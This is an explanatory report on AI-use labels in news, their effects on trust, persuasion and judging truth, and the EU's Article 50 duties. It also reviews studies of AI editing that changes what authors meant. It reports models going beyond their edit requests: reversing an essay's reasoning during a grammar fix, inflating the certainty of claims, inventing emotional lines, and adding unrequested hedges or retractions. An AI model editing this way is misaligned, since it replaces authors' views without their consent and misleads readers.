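The acknowledgements in *The Future of Truth* disclosed that Rosenbaum had used AI, but this did not help readers tell which quotations to doubt. An AI notice usually covers a whole text, unlike a citation, which is attached to a particular statement. Researchers have tested how such notices affect readers' trust, their opinions and their ability to tell true statements from false ones, and the results differ for each.

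### What a notice can state

A publisher can disclose four separate facts about AI's part in a text. The notices that Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, wrote for a reading experiment include examples of each:

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| AI played a part | "produced with the assistance of an AI tool" |
| What it did | "content structuring, language refinement, and fact-check suggestions" |
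| How much it did | "largely generated with the help of an AI tool" |
| Whether a person reviewed the result | "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human journalist before publication" |

These facts can vary independently. An AI system may write a whole article that an editor then checks line by line, or change one word in a sentence that nobody rereads. The amount of AI involvement is therefore a poor guide to the harm it can do. The bus-lane summary would misstate the shop owner's position even if a clerk had written it and an AI editing tool had only changed "might back" to "backs".

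Many labels disclose only that AI was used, not how. The same label could truthfully apply to an article whose reporter used AI to correct her spelling and to a website full of AI-generated articles that nobody has checked. Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, cite a review of 52 news organisations that had published AI guidelines. Of these, 90% required disclosure, but 82% did not specify what form it should take.

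### Trust in labelled news

Toff and Simon had 1,483 Americans each read one of three AI-generated news articles, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Some participants first saw a notice that the publisher had used AI to generate the article. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the publisher's trustworthiness at 5.5 on average, compared with 5.9 among participants who saw no notice. Relative to the spread of the ratings, this drop is about as large as the rise that Ding and colleagues found when they added citations to ChatGPT's answers.

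The notice did not detectably change how accurate or fair participants considered the article. This is compatible with the trust result because the trust question was about the organisation, while the other questions were about the article. A reader can find nothing wrong with an article and still think less of a publisher that leaves the writing to software. The publisher was also fictional, so participants had little else to judge it by. The notice might have mattered less for a newspaper they had read for years.

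Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that AI labels lowered perceived accuracy in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. For each story, they saw either the original headline or one that ChatGPT had written from the same article. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered ratings of its accuracy and willingness to share it by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points for labelling a false headline as false. The effect on accuracy was clearer than the effect on willingness to share.

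The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines. It also lowered ratings of human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals on a six-point scale. The label lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points, roughly cancelling that advantage.

The second experiment tested what readers take "AI-generated" to mean. Some participants got no definition, while others got one of three:

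| Definition | The journalist's part | AI's part | Did the label lower ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Weak | Chose the topic and wrote the article | Improved its clarity and style | No detectable effect |
| Medium | Chose the topic and supplied sources | Wrote a first draft | No detectable effect |
| Strong | None | Chose the topic and wrote the article | Yes |

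Participants who were given no definition of the AI label reacted much like those who were told that AI had done everything. When Altay and Gilardi asked what the label normally means, participants agreed most with the answer that AI wrote the whole article. Readers seem to assume full automation unless told otherwise.

In the experiment, however, participants could hardly miss the definitions, because they had to answer a question about what they had just read and then saw the definition again. Someone scrolling through a news feed doesn't get this instruction. The definitions also described who did the work but not whether anyone checked the finished text, so the experiment does not show how much a promise of human review would help.

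### Whether more detail helps

Prajod and colleagues tested short and long notices about AI use on 40 people recruited on and around a research campus. Each person read 12 short news articles in three sessions. Nobody saw a notice in the first session. In the other two, one group saw a single line about AI use above each article, and the other saw a paragraph that also covered AI's tasks, human review and how to report errors. Participants could spend a token to see the source behind an article, and after each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional news outlet.

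| | No notice | One line | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (3–15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3–15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source participants checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which participants would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Only the detailed notices lowered trust, and the drop was statistically significant only for lifestyle articles. Readers checked sources more when they saw either kind of notice. The fall in subscriptions was significant only when a detailed notice disclosed that AI had done most of the work.

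These results are tentative. The analysis covers 34 people, and the reported percentages imply that 16 saw one-line notices and 18 saw detailed ones. The session without notices always came first, which may explain some of the increase in source checking. Participants believed their tokens were limited, so they may have saved them for later. Eight said they had used one because they had reached the last article. In interviews, 22 participants mentioned interest in the topic as a reason for checking a source, 19 mentioned trust, and only four mentioned the use of AI.

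Trusting News, an organisation that advises newsrooms on earning trust, worked with Toff and ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. Its report, *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, describes a controlled experiment with Americans. Some participants read only that a news organisation had used AI. Others also read how it had used AI, then that a person had reviewed the result, and finally why it had used AI. Confidence in the organisation rose as the notice gave more information, but it was highest when there was no notice or when the notice stated that no AI was involved.

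The two studies may disagree because their short notices differed. The shortest notice in the Trusting News experiment didn't specify how much AI was used, so readers could imagine full automation, and each added fact could correct that impression. Prajod and colleagues' one-line notice already limited AI's role. For lightly edited articles, it described "an extra layer to the editing process". The longer version had less to correct, and it introduced tasks, such as suggesting fact-checks, that readers may not have wanted to leave to AI. Neither study tested this explanation, and Prajod and colleagues' groups were so small that chance could also explain the disagreement.

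The ten newsrooms also put notices on real articles and invited readers to take a survey. Of those who responded, 42% said the notice made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said it made them more likely to. These readers chose to respond, and many probably had strong views about AI. It is also hard to judge the size of a label's effect from people's own accounts of it. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, 62% of participants expected the label to make headlines seem less accurate, but the average drop in perceived accuracy was small.

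In the controlled experiments, the effect of disclosing AI use depended on the task. Participants trusted a news organisation slightly but significantly less when it disclosed using AI to transcribe interviews or analyse documents. The drop was not significant for first drafts or summaries, and disclosing AI translation made almost no difference. This pattern doesn't fit a simple objection to more AI involvement, which should have made the drop largest for first drafts. But the tests of summaries and translation also named real news brands and linked to their AI policies, so they are hard to compare with the others.

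### Persuasion

A reader may think less of a source and still adopt the opinion it argues for. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each participant gave their views on one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, then read a message in favour of the policy and answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the writer was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about who wrote the message.

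Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With the AI label, it rose 0.1 points more than with no label and 1.0 point less than with the human label. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The margin of error on the comparison with no label runs from 1.7 points less persuasion to 2.0 points more, so the AI label could have removed at most about a sixth of the average effect. The labels also made no detectable difference to how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they would share it.

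Participants noticed the AI label, since 95% of those who saw it believed that an AI system had written the message. But comparing the AI label with no label may understate the effect of disclosure, because 31% of people who saw no label also thought an AI system wrote the message. Comparing it with the human label avoids this problem, and the margin of error for that comparison includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human label, by about 3 points.

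The result also may not apply to ordinary labels, because Gallegos and colleagues described the AI model as an expert "trained in U.S. policy", which is a recommendation as well as a disclosure. A plain "AI-generated" label might reduce persuasion more. The researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors by hand, so the experiment cannot show whether any label would protect readers from a persuasive but false message.

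Other studies have found that labels reduce persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments they believed were written by AI less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. The gap was largest when the supposed human author was an expert. In studies by Ji and Zhang, described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, an "AI-written" label made messages correcting health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the effect. The same review reports that conversations with an LLM reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was larger among people who thought they were talking to a person.

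Some of this disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Asking whether an argument is persuasive invites people to judge its author, but Gallegos and colleagues measured whether participants changed their minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* mentions another study with the same split, in which learning that AI had written some advice made people rate its source as less competent but did not change their intention to use the advice. Labels seem to lower readers' opinion of the source more than they reduce the text's influence, especially when the text consists of facts and arguments that readers can weigh for themselves.

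### Telling true from false

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that an AI label reduced the credibility of true posts but not of false ones, the reverse of what would be expected if the label made readers more careful. In the spring of 2024, they showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight, basing four on articles that debunked rumours and four on the rumours themselves. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that a check had detected AI-generated content. Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

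The label lowered the credibility of correct posts by 0.2 points and raised that of false ones by about 0.7. The table, calculated from Lin and Zhang's regression, shows each group's average compared with correct posts that had a label:

| | Correct posts | False posts | Advantage of correct posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without label | +0.21 | −0.63 | 0.84 |
| With label | 0 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

Participants distinguished fairly well between correct and false posts without the label, but rated both kinds about the same when the label was present, as if they were judging the label rather than the post.

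Lin and Zhang had predicted the opposite for both kinds of post, so they devised their explanation after seeing the results. They suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, which makes factual-sounding false claims more believable, and that people also see AI as cold, which makes the explanations in correct posts less convincing. This could be right, but the experiment did not measure either impression, and a belief that machines are objective should have made the correct posts more believable too.

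The number of posts is a larger concern than the number of participants, because the finding about false information depends on only four posts. For false posts about food, the label raised credibility by 1.05 points among people with average attitudes to AI. Given the overall average, the effect for the posts about disease must have been closer to 0.4. Particular posts could therefore account for much of the result. Lin and Zhang tested for such differences and found none, but they acknowledge that eight posts are too few for a strong test.

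They also suggest that China's more favourable attitudes towards AI may explain why their results differ from Western ones. However, AI labels do not always raise Chinese readers' trust. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied 60 high-school students in Henan province and found that a simple label raised trust in automated replies on social media but lowered trust in news posts with AI-generated images. Each group had only about 20 students, so these results are only suggestive.

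Altay and Gilardi's experiments, which had far more participants and more headlines than Lin and Zhang's, found that the label lowered the credibility of true and false headlines by similar amounts. Lin and Zhang's reversal needs replication before anyone treats it as a general effect. Neither study found that a label helped readers tell true from false.

### Whether labels help readers adjust their trust

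The usual argument for labels is that they help readers give AI text the amount of trust it deserves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* gives this as one aim of the EU's rules, saying that people should be able to "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". For this to work, readers have to notice the label, understand it as the publisher meant it, and lower their trust in the right texts.

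Many readers miss the notice that AI was involved. In one of Trusting News' experiments, more than 80% of participants said they had seen a notice at the bottom or side of an article, but only 44% had seen one that appeared when they moved the cursor over an icon. For translated articles, the figure was 26%. Six of Prajod and colleagues' 40 participants missed or did not read a notice at the top of the page, even though the researchers had told them to read it. The researchers excluded them, so the results describe only people who read the notices.

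Readers who notice a label often misunderstand it. If a journalist uses AI to polish an article and labels it "AI-generated", many readers will wrongly believe that no journalist wrote it and trust it less as a result.

Even readers who understand an AI label cannot tell from it which texts are wrong. Some general caution would be justified if labeled texts were less reliable on average than unlabeled ones. But in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, ChatGPT wrote its headlines from the same articles as the original headlines. If its headlines for the true stories were as accurate as the originals, readers had no reason to trust them less.

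General caution also leads readers to reject more sound texts than unsound ones when most texts are sound. Suppose a council publishes 1,000 summaries with an AI label, of which 900 are faithful and 100 distort what someone said. If the label makes a councillor reject 5% of them, whether faithful or not, that removes 45 faithful summaries and five distorted ones. A councillor who checked the same 50 against the minutes could find the five distorted ones and keep the other 45.

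A label is therefore more useful as a prompt to check than as a reason for distrust. Prajod and colleagues' results are encouraging. When participants saw detailed notices, the share of articles whose source they checked rose by about half. But checking took one click and revealed only the headline and publisher of the original article. If a notice also raised the 1% click rate in Pew's browsing records by half, the rate would still be only 1.5%.

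Labeling some AI texts might also lead readers to trust unlabeled texts more. Altay and Gilardi tested this and found no such effect. Seeing AI labels did not lower participants' trust in the news generally, either.

### The penalty for honesty

Readers want publishers to disclose their use of AI, but trust them less when they do. More than 80% of Toff and Simon's participants said that news organisations should alert readers to the use of AI, and 94% of people in earlier research by Trusting News wanted journalists to be open about it. On Toff and Simon's evidence, if two newspapers use AI in the same way and only one discloses it, readers will trust that newspaper less.

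Readers punish publishers that disclose their use of AI, while a publisher that conceals it loses nothing unless somebody finds out. In Lachmann and colleagues' model, by contrast, animals stay honest because exaggeration is punished. Falsely claiming to have used no AI could be even more tempting than concealing it, because people in the Trusting News experiment were significantly more comfortable with a notice that ruled out AI than with one that disclosed it, and they had no way to check either.

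In Toff and Simon's experiment, the drop in trust was largest among people who already trusted the news and those who knew most about how journalists work. In the Trusting News survey, by contrast, people who distrusted the news were more likely to report a negative effect. But that survey asked readers to estimate the label's effect on themselves, while Toff and Simon compared people who saw the label with people who did not.

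In Toff and Simon's experiment, listing the news reports behind the article offset most of the drop in trust caused by the AI label. This helps honest publishers, but it also shows that a source list can weaken the effect of a label. The experiment measured ratings and did not test whether participants opened the sources, so the list may have reassured people who never used it. A publisher whose AI system had misreported those sources could attach the same list.

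### Reasons to disclose whatever the effect on trust

One argument for disclosure is that readers may care how a text was produced, even if it is accurate. This argument does not depend on whether disclosure improves their judgement. In the Trusting News survey, 30% said that news organisations should never use AI, and one of Toff and Simon's participants wanted them to "pay actual human beings for the work". Such readers could accept every fact in an article and still prefer to spend their money elsewhere, but they can act on that preference only if the publisher tells them it used AI.

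The trust penalty is also a weak reason not to disclose AI use. If readers would trust a publisher less once they knew how it worked, a publisher that doesn't tell them is keeping trust they have not knowingly given. If it thinks their objection to AI is unreasonable, it can argue with them openly. Trusting News recommends disclosure despite its own results, because readers ask for it and do not want to be deceived. For the same reason, the finding that labels barely reduce persuasion is not an argument against them. Gallegos and colleagues note that labels can still help people decide what to read.

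A stronger objection is that a truthful label can leave readers with a false belief. If most people take "AI-generated" to mean that software did everything, a publisher that puts the label on a lightly edited article misleads them. The ethical case therefore supports telling readers what the AI did and whether anyone checked it, which the label alone does not do.

More precise notices take longer to read. In Prajod and colleagues' interviews, 22 people preferred the detailed version and 11 the single line, but six warned that readers would skip long notices, and some compared them to cookie notices. Many suggested a short label with details behind a link or icon. Most people in the Trusting News experiment missed the hover notices, so hiding the whole disclosure behind a link or icon risks readers not seeing it.

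### What EU law requires

A legal duty to disclose could reduce the advantage of staying silent, because it applies to every publisher and makes concealment punishable. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has imposed such a duty since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

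Article 50 puts different duties on the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot. They must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated output so that software can detect it. An amendment to the Act gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add these marks (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

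Machine-readable marks do not inform an ordinary reader. In its guidelines on deepfakes (realistic but false images, audio or video), the European Commission (2026) states that publishers cannot rely on these marks, because people must be able to perceive a disclosure without special tools.

For text, the duty to tell readers is narrow. It applies when an organisation uses AI to generate or manipulate text and publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. According to the Commission, a text counts as published if an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. Matters of public interest cover a broad range of subjects. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists politics, public administration, justice, health, consumer safety, and scientific or financial developments open to public debate.

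The organisation does not have to label the text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Stephenson Harwood notes that the review must be substantive, and that any material change by AI after final approval ends the exemption. The guidelines also exempt standard editing, such as correcting spelling and grammar, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*.

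If a publisher labels a text only because the law requires it, the label means that the text did not meet the conditions for review and editorial responsibility, not just that someone used AI. Many readers already assume something close to this. But publishers may also label reviewed text voluntarily, and readers cannot tell from the words "AI-generated" which kind of label they are seeing.

A missing label is even harder to interpret. A person may have written the text, an editor may have approved an AI system's output, or the publisher may have broken the law. If a council in the EU put the bus-lane summary on its website without reviewing it, the council would have to add a label. It would not have to if a clerk reviewed the summary and the council took editorial responsibility, even if the clerk missed the change from "might back" to "backs". If the council only emailed the summary to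 a dozen councillors, the text would probably not count as published, so it would not need a label.

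## How AI writing and editing change what people meant

Readers can learn from a label that AI worked on a text, but not whether the author would still agree with the text. An AI system can change what a person meant in at least five ways. The examples in the table come from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026).

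| What changed | The person's version | The AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
| Strength of opinion | A lung disease is one possible explanation for a finding on an X-ray | The disease is the explanation |
| Emotional tone | Friends of the writer's roommate were badly hurt in a car crash | The same, plus "That accident has haunted me" |
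| Personal manner | "I can't stop crying" | "I cannot stop crying" |
| Selection of points | Four specific objections to self-driving cars | "the technology is imperfect" |

One edit can make several of these changes. In the first example, a student had written that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told to revise the essay for grammar, deleted "perhaps" and reversed the comparison. Its sentence still concluded that America was not ready, but the reason it gave now supported the opposite conclusion. The council's summary changed the strength of the shop owner's opinion, her tone and her manner.

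### Writing with a chatbot

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 American adults to write an essay answering "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and 55 to write with a built-in chatbot, GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users because they said the chatbot had written less than 40% of their essay and their chat records supported this. They classed the other 27 as heavy users.

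GPT-4o classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it does not, or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the control group's essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. The difference in voice was about 1.4 standard deviations, according to a rough calculation from the paper's test statistics. Yet heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group, and reported struggling about as much.

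In *TombWriter* (2026), several people who wrote stories with AI similarly felt that the text was theirs even though it did not sound like them. An author's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an AI system has kept the author's voice.

The percentage makes the finding about neutral essays look more certain than it is. The researchers randomised access to the chatbot, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness has more reason to ask a chatbot for paragraphs, and might have written a neutral essay anyway. Light users' essays resembled the control group's, which could mean that consulting a chatbot does little harm, or that people with clear views tend to use it lightly. Comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but the headline figure is not based on that comparison. It also relies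 on only 27 heavy users and on an LLM's judgement of which essays were neutral.

One heavy user's chat record suggests another explanation. This person asked the chatbot whether money leads to happiness, then asked for an "objective" opening, a more subjective passage, a conclusion and a closing line. The essay called the relationship "multifaceted". That may not have been the writer's opinion, but the writer never told the chatbot what they thought, so it had no stated opinion to distort.

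### More evidence, less of the author

Heavy AI users' essays appealed to experts and statistics significantly more often than those of the control group, which drew more on personal experience. An essay can therefore look better supported to readers who judge it by its sources, even as it moves further from what its author meant.

Two of the heavy users' essays show that the added evidence may be worth little. Both misreport a real 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, citing it for the claim that life satisfaction stops rising at an income of about $75,000. The study, *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, found that people's day-to-day feelings levelled off at about that income, but their ratings of their lives as a whole kept rising. One of the writers had given the chatbot the conclusion first, asking for a paragraph on studies showing that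 extreme wealth adds little happiness.

By contrast, one writer in the control group admitted, "I have never been extremely wealthy", before arguing that money doesn't buy happiness. Readers can tell from this how much the writer knows, but a reader who counts references would give no credit for it.

Some of the difference arose because nobody in the experiment was allowed to use the internet, so the control group could cite only what they remembered. Adding evidence also doesn't distort what the author meant if the author reads it and agrees with it.

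### Editing a finished essay

Abdulhai and colleagues studied what happens when the author has already written down an opinion. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had received comments from an expert and written a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' second drafts.

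They measured changes in content with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts. The network is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so the distance between a draft and its revision roughly measures how much the content changed. The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance in varied directions. The LLMs' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essays.

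To compare vocabulary, the researchers used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how differently two texts distribute their words. Suppose a draft reads "I fear the lane" and the revision reads "concerns about the lane":

| Word | Share of draft (P) | Share of revision (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| fear | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| concerns | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
| about | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
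| the | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| lane | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The formula compares each text with the average of the two:

JSD = ½ × Σ P × log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ × Σ Q × log₂(Q ÷ M)

In the draft, "I" and "fear" each contribute 0.25 × log₂(0.25 ÷ 0.125) = 0.25, and the shared words contribute nothing, which makes 0.5. The revision also gives 0.5, so the divergence is 0.5. Identical word counts would score 0, and texts with no words in common would score 1. (Some software reports the square root instead, which would be 0.71 here, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.)

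The students' own revisions typically scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, the LLM that changed the essays least, averaged 0.48 when asked to revise them generally, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. Even in what the paper calls minimal edits, the LLMs cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, while the students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The LLMs also used more emotional words, both positive and negative, and made the essays more formal and analytical.

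However, according to the paper's appendix, the "minimal" instruction was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which invites the LLM to replace every sentence. The figures for pronouns and adjectives therefore don't show what happens when someone asks an LLM to change as little as possible.

The instruction to revise for grammar is a better test, and it produced much smaller changes. Without the expert's comments, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by about 0.05 on one embedding measure, compared with 0.24 for its "minimal" edits. On a second measure, adding the comments roughly tripled the effect of its grammar edits, from 0.013 to 0.042. Many of the comments were about claims and evidence, so they conflicted with the request to correct grammar.

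Even when AI edits change little on average, some changes can be important. In one grammar edit, GPT-5 mini changed a student's "One point to support the use of self-driven cars" to "One strong argument in favor", although "point" was not a grammatical error. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), which tests ways to make LLMs correct grammar without rewording, notes that controlling them this way "remains difficult".

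Neither measure distinguishes a harmless change from a serious one. "The perks do not outweigh the cons" and "the cons do not outweigh the perks" have opposite meanings but use the same words, so their divergence is 0. Embeddings reflect word order, but they can also change with formality and length, and removing a single "perhaps" from a long essay may barely change its embedding. The before-and-after texts are better evidence that meaning changed, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

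A large change is not a distortion if the author makes it. The student who wrote about the car crash was wary of self-driving cars in the first draft but gave both sides. After reading the expert's comments, the student opposed making such cars popular and added that they would destroy jobs. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the same draft ended by supporting the "careful integration" of self-driving cars. Both versions took a firmer position than the draft, but only the student's own revision took the position the student wanted.

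### What AI peer reviews pick out

Professionals might take more care than students or paid participants. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore examined reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference. Detection software had classified 21% of the conference's reviews as AI-generated. The researchers took about 9,000 papers that had one human-written and one AI-generated review, and had an LLM label up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each review. The table converts their figures into shares of all reviews:

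| Point raised | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Generalisation, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 1.9% | 4.4% |

AI reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference is 0.3 points, although the paper's abstract describes it as "a full point higher".

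These figures show that AI reviews contain different points, but not that they misrepresent what the reviewers thought. Different people submitted the two reviews of each paper, and nobody recorded what the people who used AI thought of the paper, or whether they had formed an opinion. The detector may also have misclassified some reviews. If the pattern is real, a conference that receives many AI reviews will get fewer comments on whether papers are readable, even if every comment is accurate.

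### Rewriting personal stories

How something is told matters more in a personal story than in an essay on a set topic. Van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 first-person accounts of real experiences, including Reddit posts and oral histories. Each model rewrote every account under three instructions: to improve it while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice, and simply to rewrite it.

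Under the first instruction, each of the study's 13 measures of style moved in the same direction for all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Words such as "because" became rarer and phrases such as "looking back" became more common, so narrators seemed to be reflecting on events instead of living through them.

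One writer described a break-up in a long, breathless sentence that ended with "I'm absolutely broken". GPT-5.4 split it into tidy sentences, the last of which began "Even so". The facts are the same, but the writer sounds much calmer, so a friend reading the new version might worry less.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of their changes by 32%. The instruction limited what they added more than what they removed. The increase in emotional words shrank by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10% to 15%. Sometimes the instruction seemed to backfire. When one writer described messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy, Claude added "Something inside me shifted", a line that sounds like it came from a novel and has no equivalent in the original.

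Van Nuenen also tested whether software could match each rewritten story to its original by style alone. It succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by chance. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes a related measure, how much less often software can identify an author after an AI system rewrites their messages. But AI editing may not always shift style in the same direction. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) covers 273,420 AI-edited texts and 31 editing instructions, and concludes that editing is not just a weaker form of AI generation. The uniform pattern in the personal stories may be typical of broad requests to improve or rewrite a text.

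Van Nuenen argues that the rewrites mostly changed form and not content, using the same embedding model that Abdulhai and colleagues used to argue that LLMs change meaning. But van Nuenen compared the rewrites with random pairs of texts, while Abdulhai and colleagues compared LLM revisions with the writers' own revisions. In van Nuenen's study, the rewritten stories had an average similarity to their originals of 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.22 for the random pairs. A rewrite can be much closer to the original than an unrelated text is and still change it more than the writer would have.

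These requests also invited changes of style, so a writer who asks for an improved story can reasonably expect some. Van Nuenen acknowledges that the study does not show which changes human readers would notice.

### Firmer or softer opinions

The bus-lane summary turned "might back" into "backs". Belem and colleagues tested how often LLMs make this kind of change. Five models, several of them small, paraphrased 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from chest X-ray reports. The models also rewrote the findings as news and the X-ray sentences for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version sounded more certain, with no indication of which was the original.

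Even when asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed its certainty in 38% to 64% of cases, and in up to 75% when they rewrote it as news. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a statement more certain as less certain. The changes could also accumulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This accumulation is a particular concern for deep research tools that use several AI agents.

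These rates include slight differences that many readers would not notice. Human raters agreed only weakly about which sentences sounded more certain, although GPT-5.4 mini matched their average opinion better than a typical rater did. Earlier research that Belem and colleagues cite suggests that people also overstate scientific findings, with media coverage inflating about 30% of them.

*The Cost of Perfect English* (2026) reports similar changes in essays by people writing in English as a second language. In one example, a student presented an argument as a personal feeling, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max edited it into a confident directive.

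Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used human raters instead of software in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek then wrote another version from the person's paragraph, their bullet points or just a number showing how far they agreed with the proposal. The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI was involved.

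| Readers' impression of the writer (0–100) | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Extreme in their opinion | +4.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

The changes were smaller when the AI system had the writer's full paragraph, but they did not disappear. Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and 63% of the time they preferred the AI version to their own. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

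That explanation could sometimes be right. A person with firm opinions may write a hesitant paragraph because writing is hard, and a more confident version would then be closer to what they think. Comparing the two paragraphs can't show whether the AI version is closer to the writer's opinion or distorts it. But most writers said they did not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme, and it did so on average.

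In a follow-up, readers could give up to 20p to a paragraph's author, who would receive triple the amount and could return some of it. Readers gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. They gave 2.49p more where the AI version's impression differed most from that of the author's own words, and 0.58p more where it differed least. Röttger and colleagues count gains in clarity and informativeness as changes in impression, so readers may simply have trusted better writing.

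The newest models can also shift opinions in the opposite direction. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that the text would hold up under peer review. They then tracked what happened to each claim. "Retracted" means that the revision stated that a claim was false, unproven or true only in a narrower form.

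| Model | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 0.2% |

The wording of the request made a great difference. When the researchers asked the models only to polish the paragraphs, none added unsupported qualifications, and GPT-6 Astra retracted just 0.2% of claims even after three rounds. These results are more reassuring about light editing than those for the older, smaller models. But GPT-6 Astra retracted claims about as often when asked to make a paragraph scientifically accurate as when the request mentioned peer review.

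Two doctoral students compared GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers. They found that its retractions mostly corrected claims the authors had overstated, while most of the qualifications it added were of no use to a careful reader. An AI edit can therefore make a text more accurate and still replace what the author meant. Authors can accept the correction if they read the revision closely, but otherwise they will publish a change they never decided to make. These results depend on an LLM to track the claims. Two other LLMs agreed that GPT-6 Astra retracted the most, but agreed less about which claims it had retracted.

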